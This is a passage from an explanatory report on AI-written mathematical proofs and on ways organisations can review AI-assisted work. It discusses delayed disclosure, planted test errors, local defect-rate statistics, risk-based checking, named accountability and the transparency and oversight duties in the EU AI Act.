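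Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. An October post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who found most of OpenAI's papers hard to read, even for experts, and expected people to need time to write clearer versions. AI may also help write them, since one reader got a better version of one of the papers by asking Claude to rewrite it. In *OpenAI maths release*, Constantin (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

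Some objections to AI-written mathematics are unrelated to its correctness. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reported that experts accused OpenAI in August of research misconduct over earlier results. OpenAI took responsibility for the results' correctness and promised small updates to the paper. One critic said the company should meet the same academic standards as other researchers. A formal proof can't settle that complaint, which is also no reason to think the theorems are false.

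Mathematicians can value a correct AI-written proof and still want a different one. Buzzard had been formalising Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic's model finished first. He congratulated the company on the Xena blog and noted that its proof followed a 1995 exposition, while his follows a more modern approach.

How people formalise mathematics also affects how useful the result is to others. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help but worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They warn that doing this badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

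## How organisations can calibrate review of AI-assisted work

An organisation can change what reviewers know about AI use, when they learn it and how closely they check each item. It can also measure how often its reviewers are wrong. Researchers have tested some of these methods on AI-assisted work, but much of the case for them comes from forensic science or surveys of programmers.

| Option | Error it mainly reduces | Evidence on AI-assisted work |
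|---|---|---|
| Judge the work first, learn about AI use later | False rejections | An experiment measured opinions of authors, not errors caught |
| Rate the work and its author separately | False rejections | Two experiments on code measured ratings only |
| Ask who verified what | Missed defects | A form improved authors' statements; its effect on reviewers is unknown |
| Plant known errors | Neither directly, but it measures both | Experiments have used planted errors; routine use is extrapolated from forensic laboratories |
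| Check more where a defect would do more harm | The most harmful missed defects | Practitioners have helped design a workflow; its effect on errors is unknown |
| Name someone answerable for the work | Missed defects | Surveys and interviews only |

### Judging the work before learning about AI use

Forensic laboratories had a similar problem long before chatbots. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. This time, the researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments, though some of those changes may have been ordinary inconsistency. A systematic review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found confirmation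 bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, propose a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. An examiner analyses the print from the crime scene, records what she sees and how confident she is, and only then looks at the suspect's print. She can still revise her analysis, but within limits. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, let her add details but not delete any, or have a second examiner review any change to a judgment she had been sure of. Dror and colleagues want these limits because recording a change makes possible bias easier to see but doesn't prevent it.

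An organisation could review AI-assisted work in two stages. The reviewer would first read the work without its AI-use statement, list any defects, and record a decision and her confidence in it. She would then learn how the author had used AI, look for further defects if that seemed useful, and revise her decision if necessary. She would have to base any new objection on something in the work itself.

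The records would show whether learning about AI use helped reviewers find defective work. Suppose reviewers first accept 100 items, 10 of which are defective, then reject 20 of the 100 after learning about AI use. If two of those 20 are defective, the reviewers did no better than picking 20 at random, so they only became stricter. If eight are defective, the information helped them find the defective items.

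The main objection is that hiding provenance removes useful information. In Tang and colleagues' study, programmers fixed more bugs when they knew Copilot had written the code. Forensic scientists have had the same argument. According to *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, some people say context makes examiners more accurate. Bill Thompson replied with a mathematical model in which irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence. In the model, this can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

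Thompson's reply only partly applies to AI use, because AI use can be relevant to the quality of the work, while a confession is not relevant to whether two prints match. A better answer is that the organisation can delay the information instead of withholding it. *Biased and Biasing* recommends this even for information that examiners need, because relevant facts can bias them too. A reviewer who learns about the AI after her first reading can still look for the tool's typical mistakes. A second reading takes time, so the full procedure makes most sense for important decisions.

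Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on AI-assisted writing in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*. They asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as apology letters, news articles and stories, and to rate each author. They then told participants that AI had generated or edited between 0% and 100% of the text, and asked them to rate the author again. AI had in fact written all the texts. Ratings of the authors' trustworthiness, competence and likability generally fell, and fell further when the stated share was larger.

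Telling readers about the AI only after they had read the texts therefore didn't prevent a penalty for the author. The experiment can't show whether the delay made the penalty smaller, because no group learned about the AI before reading. It also didn't measure whether the delay helped readers judge the quality of the texts more accurately.

The participants' explanations show why it is useful to record a reviewer's first judgment. In 132 of 929 comments, people attributed the change in their ratings to awkward or mechanical style, though the text had not changed. A manager with both sets of notes could ask why the reviewer had not mentioned the style the first time.

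Hiding AI use is also difficult. According to *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025), evaluation that ignores how people produced the work is a "design target" that is often roughly achievable but not automatic, because even small cues such as branding can shift ratings. Reviewers may also start guessing the source. In the experiment by Akpinar and colleagues, readers who didn't know the source of an abstract often commented on clues to its authorship instead of its evidence. Promising to reveal the source later might reduce the guessing, but this is untested.

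Delaying disclosure of AI use is much easier with AI reviewers, because a conference can leave the AI-use statement out of the model's input. It can also run the same paper with different statements and compare the results, as the Antwerp team did for *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*.

### Separate ratings for the work and its author

A reviewer who can record doubts about the author separately may be less likely to mark down the work because of them. A review form could ask first about defects in the work, and about the author only if someone needs to know, for example for a promotion. A team deciding whether to merge a code change usually doesn't need a rating of the programmer.

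The experiment at the Chinese technology company supports asking reviewers to rate the author and the work separately, because AI use significantly lowered ratings of the authors but not of their code. With a single overall score, a lower opinion of the author might have looked like a judgment on the code.

Asking separate questions about the work and its author doesn't guarantee independent answers. Microsoft's reviewers gave both junior engineers and their code lower ratings, although the code was identical. Hiding author information that is irrelevant to the decision is probably safer than asking reviewers to ignore it, because people can't easily correct for information they don't realise they are using. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which every participant looked at the author's picture, but only 2% reported doing so.

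Butler and colleagues also cite a study of GitHub in which reviewers accepted women's code changes more often than men's when they couldn't see the author's gender, and less often when they could. The study was observational, so the two sets of changes may have differed in other ways. Hiding names also makes it harder for reviewers to ask the author questions, which they often need to do in software. A team could hide the name for the first reading and reveal it when the discussion starts.

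### Asking who verified what

A disclosure of AI use is more useful to a reviewer if it also reports what people checked, as ICLR's suggested wording does, because "AI was used" alone doesn't show where to look. For example, an author might write that an AI agent wrote the function that calculates invoice dates, that the author ran it on last year's invoices, and that nobody has tested it on leap years. The reviewer could then test leap years first.

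Readers seem to want to know whether a person has checked the AI's work. In Nakano and colleagues' experiment, the most common negative explanation was doubt about the author's credibility or expertise, which appeared in 144 comments. One participant found it hard to trust the author's judgment without knowing whether the author had checked what the AI wrote. Rahman and colleagues similarly recommend that code-review tools separate AI-generated claims from evidence that a person has validated, and show any remaining uncertainty.

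Authors may not disclose their use of AI unless asked. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers were more likely than writers to think disclosure necessary. When writers had used AI less intentionally, readers thought disclosure more necessary, but writers thought it less so. An organisation that lets authors decide when to mention AI could therefore miss the cases that concern readers most, which it can avoid by asking every author the same questions.

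Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form called DAISY to help researchers write AI-use statements. Researchers report how much AI helped with each of six activities, from brainstorming to proofreading, and answer questions about the tools used, safeguards and human review. The form then generates a statement that they can edit. The team estimates that filling it in takes five to ten minutes.

In a test of DAISY, 31 academics each chose a paper they had helped to write. They first wrote an AI-use statement unaided, then wrote one using DAISY. The researchers checked each statement for six items: the AI tool's name, its version, where in the paper the authors used it, for what purpose, how much, and who was responsible for the content.

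| | Written unaided | Generated by DAISY | DAISY statement after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items included, out of 6 | 1.90 | 4.42 | 4.19 |
| Said where in the paper AI was used | 16% | 81% | 74% |
| Said how much AI was used | 13% | 74% | 71% |
| Authors' comfort with the statement, out of 10 | 6.68 | 7.16 | 8.00 |

The academics had read a definition that mentioned nearly all of these items just before writing their unaided statements, and most still left several out. One author's unaided statement mentioned only grammar edits. With DAISY, the same author also reported that AI had drafted or rewritten some text and had generated or revised several figures and tables. Reporting more was not associated with statistically significant differences in how comfortable authors felt.

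Everyone used DAISY second, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Statements written with a form can also be expected to include the items it asks about. A more serious limitation is that the six items do not include what anyone checked. An author could score full marks with a statement that AI ran the whole analysis and the authors take responsibility for it. DAISY does have a field for human review, but the example statement Ahmetoglu and colleagues print says only that the authors "reviewed and verified" all outputs.

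The experiment did not test how reviewers respond to fuller statements. They might find more defects, or they might penalise candid authors more, as some AI reviewers did in the Antwerp experiment.

Authors can also claim checks they never made. One participant in DAISY's design sessions said that disclosure relies entirely on authors' willingness, "because there is no proof in any sense". A reviewer should therefore use a verification statement as a guide to what to check. Where possible, she should also ask for something she can run or inspect, such as a working demonstration of a reported bug.

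### Planting known errors

To measure how good its reviewers are, which none of these methods does, an organisation can mix items with known defects and items it knows to be sound into the ordinary work. Reviewers should know that some items are tests, but not which ones.

Undark (2026) reports that researchers at the Houston Forensic Science Center slipped mock samples with known answers into routine casework, so examiners couldn't tell whether they were working on a test or a real case. Critics of earlier accuracy studies had pointed out that the examiners in those studies were volunteers who knew they were being tested and might have behaved differently from usual.

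Natural errors are usually too rare to show reliably how many errors reviewers catch. Jarmak gives an example of 1,000 items, 20 of them defective. A typical random sample of 100 would contain two defective items, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 planted defects, missing one would change it by only 2.5 points. The example is about checking automated graders, but the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers.

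Even 40 planted defects give a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 70% of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 84%. That is too wide to rank most reviewers against each other, but results pooled across a team could be informative.

The organisation can also show an AI label on a random half of the planted items. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of defects with the label and 65% without it, but flag 30% of sound items with the label and 15% without it. The label has then made reviewers stricter but worse at telling good work from bad, and their sensitivity (d′) has dropped from 1.42 to 1.05. A manager who counted only caught defects would wrongly conclude that the label had helped.

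Researchers have already used planted errors to study AI-assisted code, as Tang and colleagues did with Copilot's bugs. In the Microsoft experiment, some reviewers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, so partway through, the researchers began requiring at least one comment. Reviewers can meet that requirement with a useless comment, so an organisation should score the defects they find rather than the comments they write.

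Planting errors to test reviewers can fail if the errors don't resemble real ones. Reviewers may become good at finding swapped variable names and still miss a design that doesn't meet the customer's needs. The best source of test items is probably the organisation's own past mistakes, including some from its current AI tools. The organisation also needs a reliable way to remove every planted error before the work reaches a customer.

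### Learning a local defect rate

A reviewer can't discount AI-assisted work by the right amount without knowing how often it is defective. Defect rates from other organisations may not apply, so an organisation needs its own log. For each item, the log should include how much AI the author used and which tool, the size and type of the work, how long review took, and any defects found during or after review.

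Suppose a software team logs 200 changes in which AI wrote most of the code, and 200 others. Users later find defects in 24 of the AI-heavy changes and 16 of the others, which is 12% and 8%. The difference looks large, but the uncertainty is larger:

standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 200) = 3.0 percentage points

The 95% interval for the difference is 4 ± 1.96 × 3.0, or about −2 to +10 points. AI-heavy changes could be slightly safer than the others or much riskier, so the log does not yet provide enough evidence to treat them differently or to conclude that they are equally safe.

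To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 12% against 8%, the team would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.04² ≈ 880 changes in each group

If it took six months to log the first 400 changes, logging 1,760 would take more than two years. The team would probably have changed AI tools by then, and the older data might no longer apply. Teams that use the same tool could pool their logs to get an answer sooner. They could also track problems that occur more often, such as failed builds, although these are a poor guide to the defects that matter most.

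A difference too large to be due to chance still might not be due to AI. The table divides the same 400 changes by size.

| | AI-heavy changes | With later defects | Other changes | With later defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 3 (5%) | 140 | 7 (5%) |
| Large | 140 | 21 (15%) | 60 | 9 (15%) |
| All | 200 | 24 (12%) | 200 | 16 (8%) |

In this example, AI-heavy changes are no riskier than others of the same size. They have more defects overall only because more of them are large. But the tool may make changes larger, so a manager might ask people to split AI-written code into smaller pieces.

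The team should compare tasks of similar difficulty. If programmers give AI the easy jobs and do the hard ones themselves, AI-heavy changes will look safer than they are.

How closely reviewers check the work also affects the log. If they check AI-heavy changes more closely, they will catch more defects in those changes before release, and fewer will appear later. A manager who looked only at later defects might conclude that the extra checking was unnecessary. The log should therefore include defects caught in review, though closer checking will also raise that count. The planted errors can help correct for this, because they show what share of defects reviewers catch in each kind of work.

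Finally, if a manager uses the log to penalise people, they will stop reporting AI use accurately, and the defect rates will become useless.

### Checking more where a defect would do more harm

Even if the difference between 12% and 8% were real, it would change few decisions about how much to check. An extra check is worth its cost when

chance of a defect × share of defects the check catches × harm from a defect > cost of the check

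Suppose an extra check takes an hour and catches half of all defects. If the chance of a defect is 12%, the check is worth doing when a defect would take more than about 17 hours to fix. If the chance is 8%, the threshold is 25 hours. At either rate, the check is worth doing for a payment error that takes 200 hours to fix, but not for a misaligned button that takes two. If AI-assisted and other work differ in defect rate by this much, the difference changes the decision only for defects that would take between about 17 and 25 hours to fix.

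An organisation could set the depth of checking mainly by what the work does. Changes to internal documentation might need one quick reading, while changes to payments might need two reviewers and a test on real data. Reviewers should then miss fewer of the most harmful defects and spend less time on work where mistakes do little harm.

Rahman and colleagues describe a risk-based review workflow that another team developed for large AI-written changes. Seventeen practitioners helped design it and 43 answered a follow-up survey, which provides some evidence that programmers find the idea sensible, but not that it catches more defects.

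This approach fails mainly when people misjudge how much harm a change could do. A one-line change to a settings file, for example, can bring down a service. Authors who want quick approval also have a reason to describe their work as low-risk, so someone else should choose the risk category, or the system should assign it based on which files the change affects.

Jarmak recommends expanding an AI agent's permissions one type of action at a time, based on its record with that type. An agent that had made a hundred good documentation changes would still need approval to alter a customer database.

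### Naming someone answerable for the work

Naming a person responsible for the work gives reviewers someone to question and users someone to contact when it fails. That person should be able to explain the work, and should agree to fix or withdraw it if it is wrong. An author who expects questions about a report has a reason to read it before submitting it, which should reduce missed defects.

Rahman and colleagues found that respondents often worried about unclear ownership. They suggest that accepting code nobody understands could leave the team with extra work when the code needs maintenance. They also cite a study, based on 16 interviews and simulated reviews, in which human code review made people collectively responsible for the code. Using a language model as the reviewer challenged this, since a model can't share responsibility the way a colleague does. These studies explain why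 people want a named owner, but they don't show that having one reduces defects.

Naming a reviewer does little good if that person has no power over the result. Jarmak argues that organisations should assign responsibility only where someone has control, and points out that a review system can record a rejection without stopping the change. When a manager gives one employee 300 AI-written changes to approve each day, that employee mostly serves as someone to blame if a change goes wrong.

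Blame can distort reviews as well. A reviewer who would be punished for every missed defect but never for a false rejection has good reason to reject anything doubtful. An organisation that holds reviewers to account should therefore count both kinds of error. It should also make authors answer for their own work, so that the last person to approve something doesn't carry all the risk.

### What EU law requires

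Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, an organisation that publishes text generated or manipulated by AI to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the economy, must label it as such. It doesn't have to do so if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

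The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, which excludes checking only spelling or grammar. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including after checking facts. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, an organisation loses the exception to the transparency obligations if AI makes material changes after the final approval.

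Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, although providers of older AI systems had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The exception for reviewed articles fits the idea that how a text was produced matters less once someone has checked it thoroughly. It also gives publishers a reason to check properly, because a reviewed article can avoid whatever discount readers apply to an AI label. But readers can't see how thorough the review was, and a publisher might be tempted to call a quick glance a review. A record of who checked which claims would help an honest publisher show that it had earned the exception.

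Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many tools for screening job applicants or deciding university admissions. Companies that provide these systems must make it possible for the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias.

This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed the timetable. The amended text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets separate dates for the part of the Act that contains Article 14. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and admissions, the duty will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For AI in products covered by EU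 safety law, it will apply from 2 August 2028.

Awareness may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In the chest X-ray research described earlier, clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Article 14 mentions only excessive reliance on AI, not the opposite error of rejecting good output. A company that trained its staff only to be suspicious could miss fewer defects but wrongly reject much more good work. It would have to test staff on correct AI recommendations as well as wrong ones to notice this.
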